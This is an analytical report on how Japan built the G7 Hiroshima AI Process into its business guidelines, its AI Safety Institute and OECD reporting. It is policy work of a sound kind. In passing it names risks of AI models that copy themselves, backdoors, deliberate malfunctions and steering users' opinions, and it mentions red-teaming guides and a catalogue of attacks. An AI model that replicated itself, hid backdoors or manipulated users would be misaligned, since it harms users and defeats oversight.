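# How Japan built the G7 Hiroshima AI Process into its national AI policy

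## What the Hiroshima AI Process asks for, and the Japanese policy it entered

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large advanced economies and the European Union, to agree on international rules for advanced AI systems. The G7 uses this term for the most capable systems, including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and launched the process that May, after the leaders' summit in Hiroshima. By December, the G7 had agreed on two lists of principles and a code of conduct, all voluntary. Japan has since incorporated these texts into its own AI policy, through guidelines for business and a safety institute in 2024, and then alongside the AI Promotion Act of 2025.

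This report distinguishes soft law, which is official guidance with no legal force, from hard law, which is binding statute that the authorities can enforce. The G7's 2023 agreement was soft law, the approach Japan had already chosen for AI.

### What the G7 agreed in 2023

In September 2023, the G7's digital ministers welcomed a background report on generative AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In their statement of 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. In their statement of 1 December, the digital ministers added a second list of principles, for all AI actors, and endorsed the full set of texts as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework.

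That framework is mostly a collection of separate texts and projects, with no provisions of its own. It includes the OECD report, the two lists of Hiroshima guiding principles, the Hiroshima code of conduct, and some joint projects, among them one on countering disinformation. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) presents it as the world's first international framework. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since dozens of governments had endorsed the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and the G7 expressly built the Hiroshima texts on them. The ministers made the narrower claim that it was the first successful framework to combine guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI.

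The developers' principles and the code share the same eleven headings but differ in detail. Under the first heading, on managing risk, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* call for internal and independent testing, for example by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats this and adds seven groups of risk for developers to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and single events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city. The code also gives more detail on what a transparency report should contain and how to guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It is,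 if anything, weaker on training data, since it lists transparency about datasets among several measures that "could" be appropriate, whereas the principles state that developers should support appropriate transparency.

The second list, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, extends the eleven headings to anyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". The G7 concede that only developers can act on some of them. Under a twelfth principle, everyone should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, and share information about new risks.

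### The eleven actions of the code

The G7 address the code to organisations that develop the most advanced systems, whether companies, universities, public bodies or civil society groups. They set no threshold of computing power or capability, so an organisation must largely judge for itself whether it belongs. In plain words, the code asks it to:

1. Find, assess and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life.
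2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish what its systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Write, apply and disclose policies for AI governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Secure models, data and premises against intruders and insiders.
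7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, by watermarks or similar means, where technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce safety, security and societal risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with major problems such as climate, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

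None of this is binding. The G7 call the code "voluntary guidance" and ask organisations to match their effort to the risk. Much of the wording is softer still, with phrases such as "are encouraged to" and "as appropriate". The preamble comes closest to a prohibition, though it carries no penalty. In it, the G7 describe as "not acceptable" any development or deployment that undermines democratic values, facilitates terrorism or poses substantial risks to safety and human rights.

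Each jurisdiction may implement the code's actions in its own way, and organisations are to follow them while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. A country can therefore keep everything voluntary or turn parts of the code into statute and still act consistently with it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code builds on and closely matches policies that G7 members already had. That probably made agreement easier, but it also makes the code's influence hard to isolate, because a national guideline that resembles the code may draw on the same older material.

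### Reporting, and the circle of supporting countries

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to find a mechanism, which became a public questionnaire called the reporting framework. The G7 settled the questionnaire's form in December 2024, and the OECD opened it on 7 February 2025.

The framework began with developers of advanced AI systems. Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May of that year, has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put a system to use), and a simpler form meant to attract smaller firms. The questions cover the code's eleven actions under seven themes, which OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists as follows:

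- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out.

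The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least once a year. The OECD publishes each submission in full after its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire gets its name and logo on an OECD web page. The OECD states that this listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code.

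Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which runs the website of the process, overstates the OECD's role when its *News & Updates* page calls the framework a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" by organisations that have committed to the code. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for reporting late, ignoring a request for more information, or acting inconsistently with its own report. But OECD staff do not examine the substance of reports, so evidence of such inconsistency would presumably have to come from outside, for example from a journalist or a former employee, and the remaining pressure on organisations is publicity.

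The subject matter does not explain why reporting is voluntary. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, of version 2.0 with the EU's binding AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Some 80% of the questions concern topics that the EU regime also covers, and 58% of these align strongly or partly with it. A company can therefore use much of the same paperwork to meet its EU obligations and to report voluntarily to the OECD.

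Japan has also gathered support for the process outside the G7. In May 2024 it led the creation of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which the foreign ministry (MOFA) describes as a voluntary framework of countries that support the spirit of the process. According to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), the group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, and a parallel Partners Community had 38 companies and other organisations. The group undertakes its 2026 action plan "on a voluntary basis". Its size is evidence of diplomatic reach but gives little indication of what any member has changed at home.

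### Japanese policy before 2023

Japan had been proposing AI rules to other governments for seven years by then. At a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, the Japanese minister proposed common guidelines for AI research and development. MIC followed up in July 2017 with its Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions.

The text with the widest scope came in March 2019: the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Its setting is Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society that uses AI and other digital technology both for growth and against problems such as ageing and labour shortages. It starts from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and sets out seven principles:

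- AI must respect fundamental rights and serve people.
- Everyone should have access to education in using it.
- Privacy needs protection.
- Society must keep the benefits and the security risks in balance.
- Competition must stay fair.
- Decisions must be fair, accountable and transparent.
- Innovation should continue across borders and sectors.

These principles concern society at large, and lawmakers and officials in particular. They don't mention red-teaming, watermarks or model weights, or single out the most capable systems. Their content most resembles the Hiroshima texts on literacy, which is the second Japanese principle and the main subject of the G7's twelfth, though the resemblance does not prove that Japan put literacy in the G7 text. The two are more alike in form. The Cabinet Office's council left developers and businesses to write their own detailed principles, and it wanted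 countries to share the results of their discussions in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework", which is a fair description of what the G7 produced four years later. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a survey of AI rule-making for the Japanese institute JIPDEC, recounts that Japan took the principles to the G20, which it chaired in 2019.

Three sets of ministry guidelines sat below the Social Principles. Ichikawa (2025) gives their dates in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. The oldest set, MIC's guidelines for developers, dates from 2017, so it could not have been built on the 2019 Social Principles, although people often describe all three sets that way. MIC's AI Utilization Guidelines followed in August 2019. In January 2022, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued its Governance Guidelines for Implementation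 of AI Principles, which dealt with how a company should organise itself to put such principles into practice. A firm that both built and used AI thus had three documents from two ministries to consult, all of which predated ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

### Why Japan preferred soft law

The fullest statement of the reasoning is METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), by an expert group of lawyers, engineers, company staff and consumer representatives. The group argued that detailed legal duties for fast-moving technology go out of date quickly and can block useful products, while companies hold the information that regulators need. Government should therefore set goals, help write non-binding guidance on how to reach them, and give companies reasons to explain what they do. The group also worried that a firm just starting with AI might read a long checklist as compulsory and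 give up. It concluded that binding requirements for AI across all sectors were "unnecessary at the moment".

Later official accounts repeat this reasoning. In *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), MIC and METI cite the lag between law and technology and the danger that detailed obligations will inhibit innovation. They add that Japan needs AI because its workforce is shrinking.

Ichikawa also gives a cultural explanation in the CSIS paper, where the main reason for soft law is that the Japanese public does not share Western anxiety about a future AI that threatens humanity, so there is little demand for precautionary rules. This may be part of the reason, but METI's report provides only weak evidence for it. In a 2017 survey that the expert group cites, respondents most often said they had no specific image of robots and AI yet, and damage from system errors ranked high among their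 concerns. This suggests unfamiliarity more than optimism. The reasons given in METI's report are mostly about companies, and much of the opinion it collects comes from industry.

Alongside soft law, Japan continued to apply existing statutes to AI, such as its personal information law, and changed binding rules in particular sectors, for instance to allow driverless vehicles on public roads. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* notes that outsiders have sometimes mistaken the Japanese approach for a "hands-off" one.

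Non-binding guidance can still affect what companies do. Some of the people METI's group heard from feared that companies would have to treat a guideline as a de facto obligation, and the group accepted that such texts have "a certain degree of influence". Ichikawa thinks soft law can work in Japan because most businesses comply with government norms, but concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors will ignore them. METI's group left for the future the questions of how to give companies an incentive to use a non-binding guideline and how to handle monitoring and enforcement.

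### The instruction to merge the guidelines

Generative AI strained this arrangement. In May 2023, the month of the Hiroshima summit, the government set up an AI Strategy Council of outside experts. The Cabinet Office's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (Tentative Summary of AI Issues), which the council soon produced, explains that the council kept Japan's existing strategy and principles while responding to the new technology and to the vision agreed at the summit. In June the council instructed MIC and METI to merge their three guidelines and update them for generative AI.

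The council gave that instruction before the G7 had published any Hiroshima principles, so the merger cannot have begun as a way of implementing the code. After that, the two efforts ran in parallel. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of the council's meeting on 8 September, shows that a report on the Hiroshima process and a first outline of the merged guidelines came under the same agenda item. The G7's digital ministers had met the day before. The ministries published a full draft in December, the same month the G7 completed its framework. In *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), an overview of the finished guidelines, MIC and METI write that they gave weight to the Hiroshima discussions.

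MIC was thus involved in both the Hiroshima Process and the revision of Japan's guidelines, which made it easy to move text from one to the other. Its involvement did not make that text binding. The Hiroshima code does not oblige Japan to adopt it or Japanese companies to follow it, and the guidelines awaiting revision were also voluntary.

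## The AI Guidelines for Business

On 19 April 2024, MIC and METI issued the *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0*, which replaced the three older documents with a single text for every organisation that develops, provides or uses AI in its work, including public bodies. The ministries describe the guidelines as soft law "without any legally binding force", but warn that a company that disregards them may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate.

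### Three roles and ten principles

The main text covers aims and principles, and a longer appendix explains how to put them into practice. Both distinguish three roles for organisations. A developer builds and trains AI models, a provider builds AI into a product or service and supplies it, and a business user uses that product or service in its work. One firm can have several roles. In MIC and METI's March 2026 summary of changes, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and supplies a system based on it counts as both developer and provider. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI outside work or those who only supply data.

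Part 2 contains ten principles for all three roles: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. Each organisation is responsible for the first seven and pursues the last three with the rest of society.

The wording of the principles indicates how much the ministries ask of organisations. Organisations "should" respect human rights and avoid harm to people and property. For fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, the usual phrase in MIC and METI's English translation is "it is important that", and for the last three principles it is "is expected to". The ministries come closest to a ban under the first principle, where they tell organisations not to develop, provide or use AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. They also remind firms to obey existing statutes,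 such as the personal information law, which bind firms whether or not they follow the guidelines.

Parts 3 to 5 add tasks for each role:

- **Developers** handle training data lawfully, look for bias in data and models, build in security from the start, and keep records that allow later verification.
- **Providers** stay within the range of uses that the developer intended, watch for bias and new vulnerabilities after launch, and write terms of service.
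- **Business users** follow the provider's instructions and take care not to enter personal or confidential data improperly. If they use AI output to help evaluate someone, they should tell that person, leave the judgement to a human and explain it on request.

A diagram in the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) shows the source of each layer. The basic values and principles come from the 2019 Social Principles, which the ministries rearranged to match foreign texts such as the OECD's. The ten common principles and the tasks for each role incorporate MIC's two older guidelines. The section on internal governance follows METI's guidelines, under which a firm analyses its risks, sets goals, runs a management system, evaluates it and repeats the process. Only the layer for advanced AI systems comes mainly from the Hiroshima Process.

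Nine of the ten principles can clearly be traced to the 2019 list, where fairness, accountability and transparency shared one heading. The exception is safety, which had no heading of its own. It could have come from a source other than Hiroshima, because the ministries also consulted principles from the OECD, the EU, UNESCO and the United States. The ministries list the Hiroshima texts among the sources for the ten principles, so those texts may have influenced the wording, but the principles would probably be much the same without the G7.

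### Where the Hiroshima texts enter

Version 1.0 contains Hiroshima material in three places. The first is section D of Part 2, which lists the twelve Hiroshima guiding principles. Businesses involved with advanced AI systems "should comply with" these as well as the ten common principles. The ministries recognise that some of the twelve apply only to developers, so they ask providers and business users of advanced AI to comply with the first eleven "within the appropriate scope" and with the twelfth, on literacy, without that qualification.

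The second place is the end of Part 3, where the ministries say developers of advanced AI "should comply with" the Hiroshima code of conduct too. They summarise what each of the code's eleven actions adds to the principles in section D. The third place is the appendix, which contains the whole code.

This layer brought in matters that the ten principles cover only in general terms or not at all:

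- independent outside testing
- public reports on what a system can and cannot do
- watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content
- exchange of information about incidents between developers
- protection of model weights, including against insiders
- dangers such as help with biological weapons, or models that copy themselves

The ministries tried to connect the two sets by noting beside each Hiroshima item which common principles it serves. Watermarking, for instance, is listed under transparency. Some items match their principles only loosely. Under the common transparency principle, organisations should give stakeholders whatever information is reasonable, and the ministries add that developers need not disclose all the documents they prepare, but the Hiroshima item listed under it calls for public reporting.

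In section D of the English version 1.0, the explanatory notes are off by one from the eighth item on, so a note about technical standards appears under the item on climate, health and education. Anyone quoting the section should check it against the Japanese original, which has the notes in the right order.

### One action followed through the text

The code's first action, on managing risk, shows how the ministries used the G7's wording. The G7 want developers to use internal and independent testing, test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, attend to the seven groups of risk, and keep technical documentation up to date.

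In section D of version 1.0, MIC and METI copied the heading word for word. They kept the call for both kinds of testing, the mention of red-teaming, and the request for records that make datasets and decisions traceable. They added a footnote defining a red team as a team that checks an organisation's security from an attacker's point of view. This definition comes from cybersecurity and is narrower than the usual meaning in AI, which also covers trying to make a model produce harmful output.

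Part 3 of version 1.0 had only two more sentences on this action. Developers should document their measures against risk and update them regularly, and every business should work with others across sectors on measures "against these risks". The ministries had left the G7's seven groups of risk out of the summary, so "these" had nothing to refer to. They had also left out the secure environments and the checkpoints. A developer who read only the main text would have learned that it should use red-teaming, but would have had to turn to the appendix to learn that the G7 wanted tests of whether a system could help with chemical weapons or offensive hacking.

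The appendix also offers practical help. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026), an outline of the current appendix, describes it as a commentary for firms working out what to do, with a checklist and worksheets. For testing methods, the appendix refers to guides on safety evaluation and red-teaming by the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a government body that studies how to evaluate AI safety.

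In the 2026 revision, the ministries dropped their summary. Section D now has only the G7's heading for this action, without the note on red-teaming. Part 3 has the G7's full text, including the checkpoints and all seven groups of risk. The English translation contains stray digits in mid-sentence ("testing 3 measures"), apparently page numbers copied from the G7's document. The main text now includes much more of the code than before. The ministries also changed the sentence that introduces it.

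### The revisions, and a weaker verb

Version 1.01 followed in November 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1"* (2025) adds the reporting framework, which had opened in February. Version 1.2 is dated 31 March 2026. In an August 2026 newsletter, One Asia Lawyers Group described it as the latest version.

Much of version 1.2 deals with changes in technology. The ministries define AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, and physical AI, which acts in the real world through machines such as robots. They advise firms to limit an agent's permissions and build in points for human judgement. They also remind firms that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are plausible reasons, not an account of how it reached the decision.

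The preface to the business guidelines now cites the AI Promotion Act and the national guideline that the government adopted under Article 13 of that Act in December 2025. Neither reference gives the business guidelines legal force, and the ministries still call them non-binding.

The treatment of the Hiroshima texts changed as follows:

| Part of the guidelines | Version 1.0 (April 2024) | Version 1.2 (March 2026) |
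|---|---|---|
| Section D: Hiroshima guiding principles | Businesses involved with advanced AI "should comply with" them | Businesses involved with any AI "should act in accordance with" them |
| Part 3: Hiroshima code of conduct | Developers of advanced AI "should comply with" it | Developers of advanced AI "are encouraged to refer to" it |
| Text of the code in Part 3 | A short summary of what each action adds | The G7's full text |

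The verb for the code is softer in the Japanese text too, which changed from 遵守すべきである ("should comply with") in version 1.0 to 参照することが望ましい ("it is desirable to refer to") in version 1.2. The G7 wrote in the code that organisations "should follow" its actions, so version 1.0 was about as firm as the G7's own wording, and version 1.2 is weaker.

The ministries have not explained why they made this change. They list it among updates on AI governance in their summary of the changes, and describe it only as a partial change in the documents the guidelines refer to. Perhaps they thought "comply" did not suit a voluntary code, or wanted to distinguish more clearly between principles for everyone and a code for a few developers.

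The new sentence in section D seems to do the opposite, since it covers every business that works with AI. Its practical effect is probably small, because the G7 wrote these principles for advanced AI systems, so a shop with a simple sales forecasting tool has little more to do. The ministries do not seem to have settled the scope. One diagram in their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) still gives section D its old title and places it in the layer for advanced AI systems.

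These changes do not alter anyone's legal duties, but they could matter if a customer, an auditor or a court uses the guidelines to judge whether a company acted reasonably. A developer of advanced AI that arranged no independent testing clearly fell short of version 1.0. Under version 1.2, it could reply that it had consulted the code, as the ministries encouraged, and decided against such testing.

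### How many firms know and use the guidelines

The best available figures come from an MIC survey in October and November 2025, which received 120 replies from 112 companies. Among respondents, 81% said their organisation knew of the guidelines, and 35% said it also shared or used them throughout the company. Some 46% had used them in their AI governance work, which MIC describes as an increase on the year before.

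The guidelines have no legal force, but at least some companies have changed their internal procedures because of them. The companies that used them mostly did so to write or update internal rules, to tell staff which guidance to consult, or to work out which risks mattered most to them. One added points from the guidelines to the risk assessment for its information security system. Another has its staff read the guidelines together at the start of each development project.

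The percentages probably overstate awareness among Japanese firms in general. MIC sent the questionnaire to members of five industry bodies, including the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association. Companies that join such bodies are more likely than others to have heard of AI guidelines, and those that answer a survey about the guidelines are even more likely to have heard of them.

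The comparison with the previous year is also weak because the October 2024 survey, which found 79% awareness, had only 80 replies and covered three of the five bodies. The two bodies MIC added included the AI Governance Association, whose members could account for some of the increase in use.

The survey gives even less evidence about the guidelines' Hiroshima provisions. Only 10 of the 120 replies came from developers, the group the code addresses, against 38 from providers and 66 from business users. Respondents could choose up to five aspects of governance that they stressed most, and they most often picked security (67), false information (59) and privacy (48). Any company that uses a chatbot would recognize these concerns, so they are weak evidence of the code's influence. MIC also asked which international AI guidelines the companies knew. The answers would have directly shown how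 widely the Hiroshima texts were known, but MIC left them out of its published summary.

### Who has filed under the reporting framework

The reporting framework is a more direct measure, since an organisation must at least go through the code's actions one by one to file a report. According to MIC and METI, 25 organisations had filed reports by March 2026, only one more than in December 2025. Nine were Japanese companies. The ministries do not name them in the guidelines, but the OECD publishes every report.

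The nine Japanese firms make up more than a third of the total, a large share for one country. It is harder to judge whether nine is a good number, because the G7 has not set a threshold for advanced systems. Without one, there is no list of companies that ought to report, so the participation rate cannot be calculated.

The ministries use the guidelines to recruit more participants for the framework. In version 1.2, developers that comply with the code "are expected to participate" in it, which is firmer wording than the guidelines use for the code itself. The ministries also tell providers that they could answer most of the framework's questions, and list benefits that participants have reported, such as better coordination between teams and a way to compare their governance with international standards. These reports come from organisations that chose to take part and concern internal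 management, so they do not show that AI systems became safer.

### Small firms and the problem of checking

One criticism of the guidelines is that a voluntary text suits companies with staff to read it. Ichikawa concedes that Japanese guidelines often fail to reach small firms. MIC and METI report that their own advisers warned that the guidelines were getting longer while local governments and small businesses were only beginning to set up AI governance. The case studies in the appendix also come from companies with resources. In 2026, the ministries updated those on NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data, and added IBM and Amazon Web Services.

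The ministries have responded mostly with practical help. METI prepared a short guide for organisations new to AI governance, and MIC prepared a chatbot that finds the relevant passages for a given role. Both were planned for release around the end of March 2026. The ministries also ask firms to match their efforts to the risk and to their own resources, so a small business user need not take the same measures as NEC. These steps are sensible, but there is so far no good evidence on whether small firms are catching up, because MIC's survey came before the guide and the chatbot and its published results are not broken down by company size.

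The other criticism is that nobody can check who follows the guidelines. The ministries rely on firms to account for themselves. Under the accountability principle, a firm should name a person responsible and regularly explain to its stakeholders how far it conforms to the common principles. The appendix also has a checklist for firms to assess themselves, but no official inspects the results.

The ministries come closest to a reply in the preface to version 1.0, where they argue against detailed statutory rules, giving their usual reasons for soft law. They do not explain there how a customer or citizen could tell a careful company from a careless one. A government could require companies to disclose their practices without prescribing them.

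The threat of lost business has the same weakness, because it works only if outsiders learn that a firm has done too little. The reporting framework makes such information public, but as of March 2026 it covered only nine Japanese companies, all of which reported on themselves.

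## The Japan AI Safety Institute

A government body with its own technical staff could do some of the checking that the guidelines and the reporting framework lack. One candidate is the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which Japan founded on 14 February 2024, two months before it issued the business guidelines. The institute advises ministries and companies, but it has only about 30 staff and cannot require developers to hand over models for testing.

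### What it owes to Hiroshima and to Britain

On 14 December 2023, the digital policy headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) issued an urgent recommendation on AI safety. The party praised the Hiroshima Process but thought the world was already looking beyond rule-making, citing the AI Safety Summit the UK had hosted in November and the safety institutes that the British and American governments were creating. It asked that guidelines for Japanese business build on the Hiroshima texts and, separately, that a new institute work with its British and American counterparts.

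Prime Minister Fumio Kishida treated the institute as separate from the Hiroshima AI Process when he announced it. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the AI Strategy Council, he presented the business guidelines as the domestic result of the Hiroshima agreement. He introduced the institute by noting that the UK and the US had set up bodies for AI safety research and that Japan needed one to work with them. He wanted it to open in January, and it opened in mid-February. METI's official notice, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), refers to the British and American institutes twice but does not mention Hiroshima.

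J-AISI itself gives Hiroshima more credit. In a presentation, J-AISI (2025) describes its founding as "following the Hiroshima AI Process and the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit". The Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024) records that J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, had already dated Japan's work on AI safety from Hiroshima at the first meeting of the ministries involved. Both events preceded J-AISI's founding, but the documents from the weeks of the decision point mainly to Britain and the US. The eleven actions in the Hiroshima code do not include governments founding testing bodies.

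The Hiroshima Process did give such a body something to do, because its code calls for testing but gives little detail on how to do it. Kishida made a similar connection that May in a video message to the AI summit in Seoul, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）* (Kishida, 2024). He called the summits and the Hiroshima Process complementary, and argued that deeper international discussion of safety was essential to get developers to carry out the code. This is a sensible reason for having J-AISI, though he gave it three months after the institute's launch.

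### Legal standing, staff and money

Ten ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies jointly set up J-AISI. The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined later. The institute's secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that METI and the Digital Agency oversee. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, and a steering committee under the director reviews projects. The director, Murakami, is a former IBM AI researcher who is also an executive at the insurer Sompo.

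METI's launch notice lists three tasks: research on standards for safety evaluation, study of evaluation methods, and cooperation with similar institutes abroad. None gives the institute authority over companies. Later proposals also rely on developers taking part voluntarily. The LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) proposes that developers around the world commission J-AISI to evaluate their models before release. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, proposes evaluating new products from companies that have signed cooperation memoranda with the institute.

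The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at J-AISI in April 2026, including people who also worked for IPA or the research institute RIKEN. It put J-AISI's funding at ¥380 million, from the 2024 supplementary budget. It listed more than 200 staff and initial funding of £100 million, or about ¥20 billion, for the British institute. The British sum is about fifty times as large, though the two may not cover the same length of time.

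Money is not J-AISI's only difficulty. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) attributes its shortage of specialists partly to restrictions on how it can treat civil servants. The report also says the institute finds it hard to act quickly because it is a "virtual organization" in which many agencies work under different information rules. J-AISI had about 30 people at the time of the report, in January 2025, and about 30 in March 2026.

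### The guides and what they draw on

Most of J-AISI's output is practical guidance. The table matches its main publications by subject to the actions of the Hiroshima code.

| Publication | What it offers | Closest Hiroshima action |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to evaluation perspectives (September 2024) | What to evaluate, who should do it and when, with examples of risks | 1: assess and reduce risks |
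| Red-teaming guide (September 2024) | How to plan and run attacks on one's own system and act on the results | 1: assess and reduce risks |
| Comparisons with US guidance (April and September 2024) | Matching terms and concepts in Japanese and American texts | 10: international standards |
| Catalogue of known attacks (March 2025) | Attacks on AI systems reported in research, and their effects | 6: security |
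| Data quality guidebook (March 2025) | How to manage the data that AI systems use | 11: training data |
| Evaluation tool (September 2025) | Free software and test data for applying the two guides | 1: assess and reduce risks |
| Incident response book (January 2026) | How to detect AI incidents and limit the damage | 2: problems after release |

The first two guides matter most, since they fill the gap in the code. A firm that has never tested its systems can learn from them how to assemble a team, decide when in development to test, and fix the problems it finds. J-AISI revised both guides in March 2025. It added material on multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, to the evaluation guide, and gave the red-teaming guide detailed procedures and sample reports from a trial on a prototype.

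The Hiroshima texts probably influenced both guides only indirectly, through the AI Guidelines for Business. In its 2025 status report, J-AISI writes that it based the evaluation guide on those guidelines and that the comparison with US guidance shaped its approach to both guides. It does not mention the Hiroshima code when describing either guide.

J-AISI's definition of AI safety covers human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, which are six of the ten common principles in the business guidelines. It does not separately list the more extreme dangers in the Hiroshima code, such as help with biological weapons or models that copy themselves. The definition suits J-AISI's readers, who mostly build or buy ordinary business systems, but it leaves out much of what was distinctive in the code.

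For the comparisons, which officials call crosswalks, J-AISI matched the business guidelines with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The work began in January 2024, before J-AISI existed. Other countries' guidance and some international standards already had crosswalks to the NIST framework, so a company can use it to trace a Japanese provision to its counterpart in, for example, Singapore. This serves the G7's aim of making national rules compatible, though the common reference point is an American document even for Japan, which led the Hiroshima Process.

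J-AISI released the evaluation tool because companies found the guides hard to apply. Its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), explains that firms had to turn general advice into specific test questions and data, which took expertise and much trial and error. The tool supplies the questions and data, and firms can adapt its code to their own systems. About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to suggest improvements. The institute has not reported how many firms use the tool.

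### Tests of actual models

J-AISI has taken part in tests of real models, mainly to improve testing methods. In November 2024, Japan and Singapore jointly chaired a session on evaluating models in several languages at the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. The network's second joint exercise, published in 2025, covered the same subject. This work is useful for Japan because a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Japanese. J-AISI has also joined red-teaming contests in Singapore. Japanese universities and the Japan Deep Learning Association helped evaluate large language models for the 2024 contest.

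These exercises fall well short of checking a new frontier model before its release. In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office found that J-AISI lacked the research staff and resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, whereas foreign institutes had dedicated test facilities and examined frontier models in advance. NEC and other contractors had built the tool that J-AISI published under its own name. J-AISI had also not looked for backdoors (hidden ways to control a model), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. In the Cabinet Office's view, the institute only produced guides for companies. That understates the value of the joint exercises, but the Cabinet Office helps direct J-AISI and had little reason to be unfair in its main criticism.

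J-AISI's agreement with the American developer Anthropic might lead to something closer to independent testing. The two signed a memorandum on 29 October 2025 to share information about evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and exchange views on where the technology is going. This partly implements the code's fourth action, under which developers share information about risks with governments. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum does not mention access to models before release, although the same document describes the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as covering such access.

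### The reporting framework and the international network

J-AISI has no evident formal role in the reporting framework. Its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the questionnaire and counts the Japanese participants but does not say that the institute helps run it. J-AISI is connected to the framework indirectly, through the business guidelines that ministries use to encourage firms to report. With METI, it runs the secretariat of the expert group that updates those guidelines. It could in principle compare what Japanese companies report with its own test results, which OECD staff do not do, but this is not among its published tasks.

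J-AISI has a larger part in the international network. The network grew out of the AI summits, separately from the G7, and J-AISI traces it to the declaration that leaders adopted in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten founding members, nine countries and the European Commission, first met in San Francisco that November. They divided their work into synthetic content, joint testing of models, and risk assessment for advanced AI systems. All three overlap with the Hiroshima code, so J-AISI can use the network to work on the code's subjects with countries outside the G7, such as Kenya and Singapore.

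The partners' priorities have since changed. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Japan kept the word "safety" and tried to keep the Hiroshima name in use. In January 2026, J-AISI and the Cabinet Office held a Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, where national institutes discussed their work. Institutes also continue to cooperate bilaterally. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported that J-AISI and its South Korean counterpart held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants.

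### Orders to grow

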